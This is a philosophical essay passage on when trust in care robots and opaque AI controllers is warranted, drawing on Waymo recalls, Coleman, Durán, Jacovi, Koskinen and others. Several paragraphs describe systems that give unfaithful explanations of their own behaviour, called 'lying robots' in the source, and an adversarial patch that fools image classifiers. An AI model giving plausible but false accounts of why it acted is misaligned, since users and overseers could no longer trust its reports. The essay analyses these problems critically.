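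Ruth also shares some of the danger. If the woman slips, Ruth may wrench her back trying to hold on, or go down with her. Ulay shared none of the danger from the arrow, and Abramović depended on his skill and on his not wanting to kill her. When the person being trusted doesn't share the danger, it helps if somebody can see what they do. Dunning and colleagues report that people trusted just as often when their choice was completely private, but their trust was then honoured less often.

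A care robot loses nothing if the person it is helping falls, and nobody can shame it. But its performance also doesn't decline when a family member leaves the room. Watching a human carer can make her more careful, while watching a robot helps only if the observer can reach the emergency stop in time.

### Failures without a human counterpart

A replacement carer is a stranger on her first day, but the woman she looks after already knows a good deal about her. Tired people slow down before they drop things, people grimace when a load is too heavy, and anybody able to fasten a sling will also notice a child under the bed. The woman has learned these things over seventy-odd years, so she can leave most of them out of any agreement with the carer.

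None of them applies to the robot. A robot that has lifted her smoothly five hundred times might misjudge the edge of the bed because it has a shiny new cover. Films can also give people the wrong expectations. The roboticist Paul Robinette told Hannibal and Weiss that people see super-strong, super-fast robots on screen, while real ones can't get over a single step, or they mistake a bush for an impassable obstacle.

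A crash on 8 May 2026 involving a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows how odd such failures can be. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the car stopped when a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A learner driver might misread a police signal, but it is hard to imagine one understanding it and then assuming it no longer applied because a lorry was in the way.

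Other robot failures resemble human ones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, concerns Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road, a mistake plenty of human drivers have made. It is hard to tell beforehand which kind of failure to expect. A person's success at one task is fair evidence about neighbouring tasks, but with a robot the woman needs evidence about the task itself, in her own room or one very like it.

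### One fault in every unit

If one carer misjudges a lift, the carer next door is no more likely to misjudge hers. Robots that run the same software do not fail independently, because they share its faults. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, and that all 3,871 cars involved had the defect. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

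Failures with a shared cause can take much longer to show up in the evidence than independent ones. Suppose a thousand bedrooms have the same robot, which does one lift each morning and lets the person fall in one lift in a thousand. If the failures are independent, there will be about one fall each morning across all the bedrooms, or about thirty a month. If they all come from a shared fault that appears on one morning in a thousand, there will probably be no falls for a long time, then a thousand on the same morning.

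Each user runs the same risk in both cases. If the robots fail independently, a month without a fall anywhere would be excellent evidence that the real risk was much lower. With the shared fault, the chance of such a month is about 97%, so the woman learns almost nothing from it. She would be wrong to count thirty thousand good lifts as thirty thousand separate pieces of evidence. The thousand falls would also come on the same morning, so borrowing a neighbour's robot would not help.

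Copying also has a benefit, since one repair can reach every unit. All the affected Waymo cars had new software by 29 June, but the trouble with closed lanes continued. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that in November California barred the company's cars from its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that that month's recalls covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet.

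### The robot's own vulnerabilities

Hannibal and Weiss propose that research on trust should consider what can go wrong for the robot as well as for the person. Most earlier studies had treated a robot's vulnerability as something it says, such as a confession of weakness during a game. Hannibal and Weiss object that this only mimics human vulnerability, and that robots have their own kinds. They interviewed eight robotics experts for 30 to 40 minutes each about how a robot could be vulnerable, and sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of vulnerability under four themes.

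| Theme | Kinds the experts named | In the bedroom (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Mechanical, sensory, functional, security | A worn bearing, or talcum powder on a camera |
| Processing | Understanding, learning, decision-making | The software takes a heap of blankets for a body |
| People | People in the way, people who misjudge what the robot perceives, malicious people | Ruth assumes the robot has detected the cat |
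| Setting | Infrastructure, environment, time | Someone has moved the armchair |

These themes make a good checklist for anybody writing a contract, because half of them concern things outside the robot. A manufacturer can test bearings in a factory, but not how a bored grandson will treat the robot. Several experts mentioned people who kick, push or hit robots on purpose.

The list contains only what eight specialists thought of, though, and doesn't show how often each weakness injures anyone. Two of the eight doubted that "vulnerability" was the right word. Allan Wagner thought it suggested some kind of will or intention, and Birgit Graf preferred to talk about situations where the robot could run into problems. Their doubt matters when Hannibal and Weiss discuss mutual trust, in which robots would also have to trust people. Unlike Ruth's vulnerability, the robot's gives it no reason to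 take care, because, as Hannibal and Weiss accept, it has no inner life. Ruth should regard its weak points as further ways for her to get hurt.

Hannibal and Weiss also want researchers to examine whether an encounter involves risk, uncertainty and vulnerability, instead of asking whether robots have the right properties to be trusted as people are. Experimenters can then study trust without settling the long argument about what robots are. But these conditions don't show whether the trust is warranted, because they can be present whether the robot is sound or has a cracked arm.

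This line of work has not yet tested bodily danger either. Hannibal's dissertation, *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation* (2022), describes online studies in which a robot helped people shop for clothes and subtly violated their trust, for example over their privacy. People felt vulnerable, and the feeling was correlated with how much they trusted the robot. In the follow-up study, it was only slightly correlated with whether they would deal with the robot again. Shoppers may put up with a nosy robot because it is useful or amusing, so their responses are a poor guide to how people behave when a robot might drop them.

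### When the risk is worth taking

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treats the decision to trust as a bet that depends only on how much one may lose, how much one may gain, and the chance of winning. His main example is a banker at Hambros in London who has a few minutes on a Friday afternoon to decide whether to put up £200,000 for a Norwegian shipowner, with nothing in writing.

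For the lifting robot, take staying in bed as the starting point. Let *G* be how much better off the woman is in the armchair, *L* how much worse off she is after a fall, and *p* the chance that the lift succeeds. If she accepts many such lifts, her average result per lift is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Accepting is better than staying in bed when this is above zero, that is, when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Dividing both sides by *G* and by (1 − *p*) gives Coleman's rule: accept if

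*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*.

The 0.29 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game comes from the same formula. The player could lose 2 dollars or gain 5, so *p* had to exceed 2/7.

Suppose a fall is 999 times as bad as a good transfer is good. Then *p*/(1 − *p*) must exceed 999, so *p* must exceed 0.999. At exactly 0.999, a thousand lifts bring on average 999 gains of one unit and one loss of 999 units, which leaves her no better off than if she had stayed in bed.

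The answer depends a lot on what she would do otherwise. On Sundays no carer comes. Suppose a whole day in bed is nine units worse than an hour's wait for Ruth. The armchair is then ten units better than bed and a fall is 990 units worse than bed, so the ratio drops to 99 and she should accept any robot that succeeds more than 99 times in 100. She would be right to accept a robot ten times as likely to drop her because her alternative is so poor, and somebody should ask why she has no carer on Sundays.

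On weekdays, the alternative to the robot is Ruth. If Ruth succeeds in 9,998 lifts out of 10,000 and the robot succeeds in 9,995, using the robot is better than staying in bed but worse than relying on Ruth, unless the woman has some other reason to prefer the robot, such as sparing Ruth's back.

### Limits of the rule

Coleman's rule assumes a person who neither avoids nor seeks risk and can let gains and losses average out. Some injuries prevent this averaging. A robot that succeeds in 9,995 lifts out of 10,000 passes the 0.999 test on each lift, but over ten years, at two lifts a day, the chance of at least one fall is about 97%. She still comes out ahead by the rule, but a fall that breaks her hip may end the lifts, and with them the later good mornings that were supposed to make up for the fall.

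If she treated such a loss as infinite, no value of *p* below 1 would be enough, and she could not let Ruth lift her either. A more workable repair is to set a separate limit on the yearly chance of a serious fall and apply the rule only to robots that stay within it. The formula can't supply that limit, so she has to use her own judgement.

Bodily losses are also hard to estimate in advance. Coleman describes a schoolgirl who let a boy she hardly knew walk her home through a wood, where he assaulted her. He observes that she could not have known how bad the physical experience or its psychological after-effects would be. The banker, by contrast, knew that he could lose at most £200,000.

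Coleman himself says the probability is often the least known of the three quantities. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, points out that calculative theories of trust assume people can attach a probability to any future event. On the morning after a software update, the woman may have no reliable estimate, or only a range, say from 0.99 to 0.9999. Her threshold of 0.999 lies inside that range, so she can't use the rule to decide.

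In this situation, Coleman advises looking for information that moves the estimate well clear of the tipping point. That is harder for her than for the banker, because her tipping point is so close to certainty that an error of one in a thousand in the estimate can reverse the answer. Ruling out an error that small would take a great many lifts.

### Stakes and evidence

By Coleman's rule, the more she stands to lose, the higher the chance of success must be. People often claim that higher stakes also call for better evidence about that chance. Two robots might each have an estimated success rate of 0.9995, one based on a hundred thousand recorded lifts in bedrooms and the other on a salesman's guess. The rule gives the same answer for both, but most people would get into only the first.

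The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic defence of this view in 1953. He argued that scientists never prove a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. More recently Jason Stanley, and separately Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, have argued that stakes affect even whether a person knows something. On views like theirs, a morning's demonstration might be enough for Ruth to know that the robot can carry the laundry basket but not that it can carry the woman, even if the two weigh the same and the robot handles them identically.

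Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis and leave the decision to whoever has to act and knows what is at stake. Critics of Stanley, Fantl and McGrath similarly find it strange that a person could lose knowledge merely because more now depends on being right, while the robot and the evidence stay the same. They say the stakes change only what it would be sensible to do.

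The dispute hardly matters for the woman, because all these philosophers could tell her to stay out of the second robot until somebody has tested it. It matters more for an inspector. If he reports a success rate and its uncertainty, he is doing what Jeffrey recommends, and she can weigh the figure against her own possible losses. If he only issues a pass, he has already decided how much risk is acceptable, so Rudner's point applies fully to him, and he should say whose losses he had in mind. A pass he granted with hospital staff standing by may be too lenient for a woman alone on a Sunday.

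Demanding more evidence also has drawbacks. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, observe that demonstrating trustworthiness gets harder as systems become more complex and their uses more critical, so evidence tends to be scarcest where people most want it. Meanwhile the woman waits in bed, which is also bad for her. High stakes justify caution only to the extent that refusing the robot is safer than using it.

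### People who did not choose

So far, *L* has included only the losses of the person who accepts the lift. The grandson who runs in, the plumber and Ruth can also get hurt.

Driverless taxis have already raised this problem on public roads. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. In one of them, a car stopped briefly for a school bus and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. Waymo had updated its whole fleet's software, and the regulator says most of the incidents came after the company reported the update complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. A passenger may have read about these incidents and decided the ride was worth the risk, but the pupil had no such choice.

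Adding other people's losses to the sum assumes that the woman's gains can make up for their injuries. With the robot that succeeds in 9,995 lifts out of 10,000, she gains half a unit per lift on average. Suppose each lift also has one chance in 100,000 of an arm striking her grandson, and that his injury would count for 10,000 units. This takes off a tenth of a unit, so the total is still positive, at four-tenths of a unit per lift. But she gets the whole gain, her mornings in the armchair, while he risks a broken arm without having been asked.

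Her trust cannot justify the risk to him either. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who talked himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sincerely believed it was safe when it sailed with a load of emigrants. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths because his evidence gave him no right to that belief, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The woman may be more careful than the shipowner, and her trust may even be warranted, but that would only show that she has good reason to accept the risk for herself.

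People impose risks on each other all the time without asking. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and a rule that required everyone's consent would stop all traffic. Pedestrians put up with cars because speed limits, driving tests and brake inspections protect them, and because most of them travel by car or bus themselves, not because each driver trusts his own brakes. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The grandson might meet this condition, since he benefits from having his grandmother up and dressed. The plumber benefits very little, apart from whatever protection the same rules give him in other people's houses.

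Ruth's case is less clear. She knows about the robot and enters the room anyway, but she may lose her job if she refuses. Even the woman's consent can be doubtful. Hannibal remarks that elderly people may seem to trust a robot that helps them out of bed when it was a care home or their family that wanted it, and she limits her research to people who are free to choose. If the daughter ordered the robot and the agency stopped sending a second carer, the woman's use of it is weak evidence that she accepts the danger.

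Chance and colleagues count "unintended users" among the people with a stake in whether a system is trustworthy. These people need protection that doesn't depend on anything they do. For example, if nobody has told a visiting plumber that saying "stop" halts the robot, the robot has to detect him and keep its arms away from him without his help.

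## Whether trust requires seeing inside the robot

A visiting plumber cannot check that the robot will keep its arms away from him, and neither can the woman or Ruth. Somebody could look inside the robot, follow how it decides where to move, and find out whether it takes account of people like him.

Looking inside might work with an older robot. Its engineers wrote the control program as a list of rules, such as "stop if the load on either arm drops suddenly", and other engineers can read them. But suppose the manufacturer has replaced the rules with a *learned controller*, a neural network that takes in camera images and arm-load readings and puts out commands for the joints. A training program adjusted several million numbers in the network until simulated lifts, and later lifts of a dummy, went well. The engineers can print out all of those numbers and still not know why the robot hesitates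 when the curtains are open.

### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know, at the time, everything in it that bears on whether to accept its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given human limits, she could never know all of these things.

The old program was opaque to Ruth, but she could learn to read code or ask somebody who had read it. If the company kept the code secret, it could publish it. The learned controller, however, is opaque even to the people who built it.

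*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) separates two reasons why someone might not know the steps of a computation. She may have no access to them, because the computer generates and discards them too fast. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time a person has. Suppose the controller recalculates its commands 50 times a second, and each round takes ten million multiplications. A twenty-second lift then takes ten billion multiplications. An engineer who recorded them all and checked one every second, without stopping, would need about 317 years.

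Nobody would try to understand a robot that way, and Durán and Formanek allow for shortcuts. Someone who already knows how a circuit adds two digits can treat the addition as a single step. People understand large hand-written programs similarly, one module at a time. That is why Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, blames opacity on modellers who neglected sound software engineering. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, since each layer of a program hides how the layer below works.

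Newman's advice still suits most of the code in a robot, including the code that handles the stop command. It helps much less with the network, because nobody designed its numbers in modules. Researchers who probe networks sometimes find parts with a recognisable function, so opacity is a matter of degree. But nobody can yet read a controller like this one the way an engineer reads the old rules.

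### The case for looking inside

The best argument for transparency is that a machine can do the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose the controller locates the woman's body by looking for the edge of her yellow blanket, and with that blanket on the bed it lifts her perfectly a thousand times. Someone who knew only that record would expect another good lift when the blanket was in the wash, but seeing what the controller was tracking would lead them to expect trouble.

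Looking inside a robot can also help people judge a single lift. A success rate is an average over many lifts, whereas a true account of what the controller has registered this morning would concern the next one. After an accident, the same access would help engineers find the fault. OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters* similarly lists traceability and accountability among the benefits, and holds that trust is built on understanding. It adds that users who understand a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations, but that is a benefit only if the recommendations are good.

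In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola and colleagues say they think a robot needs two abilities for people's trust in it to be justified. One is human awareness, which means having models of human thought and behaviour good enough to interpret what people are doing, for example by following their gaze. The other is transparency, which for them includes the robot communicating its intentions and the reasons for its decisions.

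They argue that neither ability is much use alone. A robot that announces the lift while the woman is putting in her hearing aid has not communicated with her. One that reads her moods well but reveals nothing about itself may win blind trust. A robot with both abilities would notice that she was looking at the door, wait until she turned back, and then tell her it was about to start.

Mazzola and colleagues also accept that too much information overwhelms people. They want everyday users to get simpler explanations than developers do, and they want robots to combine speech with movement and pictures. Theirs is a position paper, so it offers a design proposal without testing whether people's trust in such robots is better placed. (Experiments on transparency have mostly measured how much trust people report.)

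This is a strong case for robots that communicate well, but much of what Mazzola and colleagues call transparency doesn't involve seeing inside the robot. A robot can announce that it will lift the left side first without revealing how its controller chose that side.

### Predictable, explained and still dangerous

To trust a robot, the woman would have to expect it to keep its contract. Being able to predict what it will do is not enough, although an essay in Scientific American holds that trust is grounded in predictability. If the robot scraped her neck with its left forearm on every lift, always at the same moment, she could predict this perfectly, and it would be her reason for not trusting the robot.

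Ruth doesn't need to predict the robot's every movement either. Bus passengers cannot foresee each turn of the steering wheel, but they need to predict that the bus will stay on the road. Ruth likewise needs to predict that the robot's elbow will stay away from the woman's face, even though she cannot say to the centimetre where it will go. Trust therefore requires some predictability, but only about the things the contract covers.

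A robot's explanation can mislead in a way that silence can't. Suppose the robot halts halfway through a lift because a motor has overheated, but says, "I stopped because you looked uncomfortable." Ruth rearranges the pillows, whereas she might have rung the engineer if the robot had given no explanation. Mazzola and colleagues recognise this danger in robots that use large language models to explain themselves. Such explanations can be fluent and convincing without reflecting what happened inside the system.

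Some researchers produce explanations of this kind deliberately. Páez's *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* describes AI rationalization, a method Ehsan and colleagues developed that explains a machine's behaviour as if a human had done the same thing. It sacrifices accuracy for quick answers that non-experts find satisfying. Páez remarks that, in a sense, this creates lying robots.

*Justifiability and AI* distinguishes motivating from normative reasons, which shows what is wrong with such an explanation. A motivating reason is what actually moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. Suppose the woman's foot had caught in the sheet when the motor overheated. A robot that mentioned the foot would be giving a good reason to stop. But the foot played no part in the stop, so if it catches again when the motor is cool, the robot will keep lifting.

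### Trust from reasoning and trust from behaviour

Seeing a system's true reasoning doesn't always help the user. Jacovi and colleagues use "intrinsic trust" for trust that comes from a system's reasoning. It requires that the user understand the system's true reasoning and that this reasoning match what she already considers good reasoning. A small decision tree is easy to follow because it reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. But if she knows nothing about its subject, she can follow every branch without knowing whether the branches are sensible.

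The understanding can be quite coarse, though. In their example, a patient trusts a doctor more because the doctor cites respectable studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, only to know that they are respectable and support the doctor's claim. Ruth has views of this sort about lifting. She thinks the robot should not begin to raise the woman until both arms are underneath her, and that the colour of the blanket should make no difference. A light that accurately showed when the controller had registered both arms in place would give Ruth some trust of this kind, though she knows nothing about neural networks. It would not help her judge how sharply the robot may bend a stiff hip, because she has no firm view about that.

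Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour. It resembles trust in a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or who graduated from a school with strict examiners. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation scheme. It requires both that the system be trustworthy and that only a system able to keep the contract could pass the evaluation.

They list three sources of such evidence: an expert's opinion, records from actual use, and test sets, which are collections of cases with known right answers. Using data this way rests on three assumptions. Suppose the manufacturer reports 500 successful lifts of a dummy.

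- The data must represent the situation that matters. Dummies don't flinch or grab the bedpost.
- The situation must not change much over time. The woman may lose weight, or buy a softer mattress.
- The measure must represent the contract. If the testers counted every arrival in the armchair as a success, a robot that bruised people on the way there would pass.

An expert who vouches for the robot doesn't share the woman's risk, since it will never hold him in its arms. Jacovi and colleagues point out that whether to believe him is a question of trust between people. So evidence from behaviour still depends on the inspector's honesty and competence, which matter as much as Ruth's.

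### Computational reliabilism

The fullest philosophical defence of relying on opaque systems without looking inside them is *computational reliabilism*. It descends from process reliabilism, a theory associated with Alvin Goldman, according to which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, people who see rain are justified in believing that it is raining, even if they cannot explain how eyes work.

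Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output.

- *Through transparency.* She is justified if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and she has reasons to believe that it did take that path.
- *Through reliability.* She is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of diverse reliability indicators.

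A reliability indicator is a method, metric, practice or expert judgement, outside the system's inner workings, that gives reason to think the system is reliable. Durán's everyday example is a microscope. We have reason to believe an observation made with one because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists have the training to accept or reject what the users report.

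Durán defines reliability as a propensity instead of a track record. A reliable instrument would usually do well across an appropriate range of cases if those cases came up. A robot that would slip on a wet floor is unreliable on wet floors, even if every floor so far has been dry.

### The face classifier

Durán's main example is a system that looked accurate, but whose results no one had reason to believe. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network picked out traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and classified each face as criminal or non-criminal.

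The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán reads this as about 95% accuracy, though strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen "criminal" photo above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. To check whether the network had merely memorised the photos, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They also tried to rule out effects of lighting, camera angle and clothing. They were confident enough to announce a law about the normality of non-criminals' faces.

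Durán argues that they had no justification for calling anyone a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection with the research on either. He compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted well but got the motion of the planets wrong. He also thinks transparency would not have helped, because it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it.

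This last claim goes too far. Anyone who learned that the network judged people by the curve of their mouths would have good reason to ignore it. By Jacovi and colleagues' account, their distrust is warranted because the network's reasoning clashes with what people consider good reasoning. Durán concedes that a defender of after-the-fact explanations could argue along similar lines. The example shows that explaining how the network works could not justify its verdicts, but an explanation could discredit them.

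The classifier also causes some difficulty for the reliability definition. The network looks reliable because it gave the expected label for most of the photos it had. If the label meant that a face resembled the ones in the second pile, it was usually right, but the accuracy figure was no evidence that the person was a criminal. An engineer makes the same mistake if he infers "the robot is safe for her" from "the dummy reached the armchair 998 times in 1,000".

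Even if the figure were accurate, it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Suppose one person in a hundred is a criminal and the network correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about five out of six people flagged would be innocent.

### The indicators applied to a learned controller

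Durán sorts reliability indicators into three types. He discusses scientific algorithms, not robots, so the last column of this table is an invented application.

| Type | What Durán includes | For the lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Data handling, validation, benchmarks, tests on unfamiliar data, treatment of errors | The controller lifts dummies of many weights, with bedding and lighting that were absent from its training |
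| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and accepted theories built into the system | Physiotherapists set limits on pressure and joint angles, and engineers use a mechanical model of the human body |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by a wider community | Another laboratory repeats the tests, and carers' complaints reach people who can change the design |

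No type is sufficient alone. Durán's example of bad technical practice is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults gave patients radiation overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to catch software failures. Its programmers could have read the code, but that did not prevent the overdoses.

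The face classifier did well technically but lacked the second type of indicator. Durán calls systems like it "just a bunch of data analysis". A controller that learned to lift purely by trial and error would fit that description, since nothing in it would represent a spine or a bruise. Durán allows that belief in such a system may still be warranted if experts in the field later check its outputs against what they know. For the robot, physiotherapists would judge many of its lifts by the standards they apply to carers.

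BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, shows why scientific grounding isn't enough either. It used accepted knowledge about genes, drugs and diseases to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers behind the proposal largely agreed and accepted limits on when the system's output was reliable. Later laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug.

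Another of his cases suggests a risk in training a robot on records of real lifts. Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be and rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors had wrongly assumed that the predictions were for patients who all received the same standard of care. Similarly, if two carers always stood beside a care home's frailest residents, its records would show that frail people rarely fall. A controller trained on those records might learn to handle a frail person less cautiously, even in a bedroom where nobody is standing by.

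The theory needs two adjustments before it fits a robot. First, an algorithm usually outputs a statement, but a controller outputs a movement, so the belief to justify is that the robot will keep its contract during this lift. Second, "most of the time" is far too low a standard. A scientist can throw away a wrong prediction, but the woman needed more than 999 successes in 1,000, given the earlier figures for a fall and a good transfer.

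A harder problem is that the reliability definition sets a condition on the algorithm but none on the person. Anna trusted her robot because of its soothing padding. If the robot were reliable, by this definition she would be justified in believing that each lift will go well, but her trust would still be unwarranted. For trust to be warranted, the indicators of reliability have to affect it, either directly or through people who follow them. If the physiotherapists withdraw their approval, Ruth has to hear about it and be able to stop the lifts.

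### Whether a machine that cannot explain itself can deserve trust

In *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), the philosopher Sam Baron rejects the common claim that trust in AI requires explanations. He grants that explainability may well be necessary for some kinds of trust, but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI and that the appropriate kinds don't require it.

An explanation can be part of trust between people. After a rough lift the woman can ask Ruth what happened, and Ruth can say that she was rushing because of the bus. The woman can then judge whether that was a good reason, and Ruth can be ashamed of it. On accounts like Jones's or Hawley's, people can't trust the robot in this way, so the lack of an explanation doesn't deprive it of such trust. People can still trust the robot to do its task, and they can have good grounds for believing that something works without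 knowing how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain.

Ning Fan replied that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. As Robertson states it, Baron's claim is that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good evidence from past cases about future ones.

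Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate being trustworthy from being known to be trustworthy. Fan's reply is titled *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. But if trustworthiness means deserving trust for a stated task, a robot that would never drop anyone is trustworthy even if it cannot explain itself, though people may have no reason to think so. Opacity then makes it harder to find out whether the robot deserves trust, but does not make it undeserving.

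The remaining question is what makes an inductive basis sound. Duede (2022) argues that past reliability alone, which he calls brute inductive considerations, cannot justify scientists in relying on deep learning models. The aspirin comparison shows why this objection is serious. This year's tablet contains the same molecule as last year's, so seventy years of evidence applies to it, but the robot's software changed last Tuesday. A record of good lifts will therefore not meet Baron's condition without some reason to think that the new version behaves like the old one.

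Truong, Puranam and Testlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, go further and argue that trust may have to come before explanation, because explanation is sometimes impossible. That may describe how people come to trust, but it doesn't show that they should. If nobody can explain a robot and nobody has tested it, it is sensible to leave it switched off.

Explanations also have uses besides supporting trust. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews four papers that deny any need to explain opaque algorithms, and concludes that responsible AI may still require it. Cheon (2025) argues that making algorithms explicable serves the people who receive decisions as well as those who make them. Suppose that one Sunday the robot refuses to lift the woman. Even if its refusals are right 999 times in 1,000, she needs to know that a wrinkled sheet is the problem so that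 she can smooth it out.

### Who can answer for an opaque system

Scientists faced the same question when they began using opaque AI systems in research. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the widely held view that modern science cannot work without trust. No member of a large team can check everything the others do, so each must trust the others to be honest and careful, and that trust can be betrayed.

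On this view, scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody does understand it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen remarks that people who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders, not the bridge. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque system, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it works. She concludes that reliance on such a system is blind.

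Koskinen describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, psychedelic-looking patch that anyone could print out and place in a scene. Image classifiers then labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it and whatever the lighting or camera angle. It is not entirely clear why this works. A lifting robot also uses cameras, and nobody knows which everyday objects, such as a cushion cover, might have a similar effect on it.

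She objects that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use these systems but leaves out responsibility. The systems stay opaque however much people test them, and they can't be held responsible for anything. She is particularly concerned about value choices. A tighter grip on the woman means fewer falls but more bruises. An engineer chose the grip in the old program and could defend that choice, whereas training set the balance in the learned controller, possibly without anyone considering it.

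Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. For example, a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the plaques, mention her training on thousands of scans, and cite her past accuracy, but she cannot guarantee that nothing else influenced her, because people don't have full access to their own thinking. If trust required that guarantee, nobody could trust any scientist, which Peters thinks is absurd.

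He also thinks developers are responsible for their systems even when they can't follow every step, because they choose the data, the training and the tests, and decide whether to release the result. He argues that Koskinen's view would let developers escape responsibility for knowing how their system works by pointing out that it is opaque. Koskinen answers that they remain morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for having built such a tool.

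Peters thinks trust requires more than a good success rate. He says scientists can trust developers who ensure their models are accurate, have experts verify and validate them, design and update them with scientists in the field, monitor and constrain them in use, and provide after-the-fact explanations that are understandable, consistent and sufficiently faithful. How faithful the explanations must be may depend on the stakes.

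Peters's argument succeeds against anyone who demands full transparency. It doesn't show that the robot warrants as much trust as Ruth, though, because people have a lifetime's knowledge of the mistakes other people make. A radiologist, for example, is unlikely to mistake a brain for a toaster. Peters partly allows for this, since he thinks that trust comes in degrees and that research using AI may warrant less of it than research by people alone.

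The methods he recommends also narrow the gap between looking inside a system and watching what it does. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate which features of an input most influenced a particular output. These estimates can be wrong, so developers test them, for example by hiding the highlighted feature and seeing whether the system's performance falls. They can also compare several tools, or check whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly. No single method is foolproof, but agreement between them is some evidence that the explanation is right.

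In the bedroom, a tool for explaining the controller might suggest that it is tracking the edge of the blanket. The engineers would then swap the blanket and check whether the lifts get worse. They can get the idea from the explanation, but they have to confirm it by experimenting on the robot's behaviour.

### Robots that seem to have minds

People usually make sense of each other by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. Páez calls doing the same with machines *robot mindreading*, and asks whether engineers should encourage it. He finds the evidence that people do this inconclusive, and the evidence that it increases their trust in robots even weaker. He mainly argues that even if it did increase trust, encouraging it could hinder efforts to understand how robots make decisions.

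A face, a sympathetic voice and human-sounding reasons help people feel that they understand a robot. But they don't show what its controller computes, and Páez thinks they tend to make the real factors in a decision harder to see. Displays that do show some of this, such as live diagrams of the software's internal states, make it difficult to think of the robot as a being with a mind. He thinks that helping people see a robot as having a mind and showing them how it works tend to hinder each other, but he doesn't claim that the two aims are incompatible in principle.

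Páez considers whether users might be entitled to believe a robot's account of itself in the way people normally believe each other. Some philosophers hold that we may accept what others tell us unless we have reason to doubt it, since communication would be impossible otherwise. Páez finds this insufficient in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance, where people will demand reasons that match the actual decision process.

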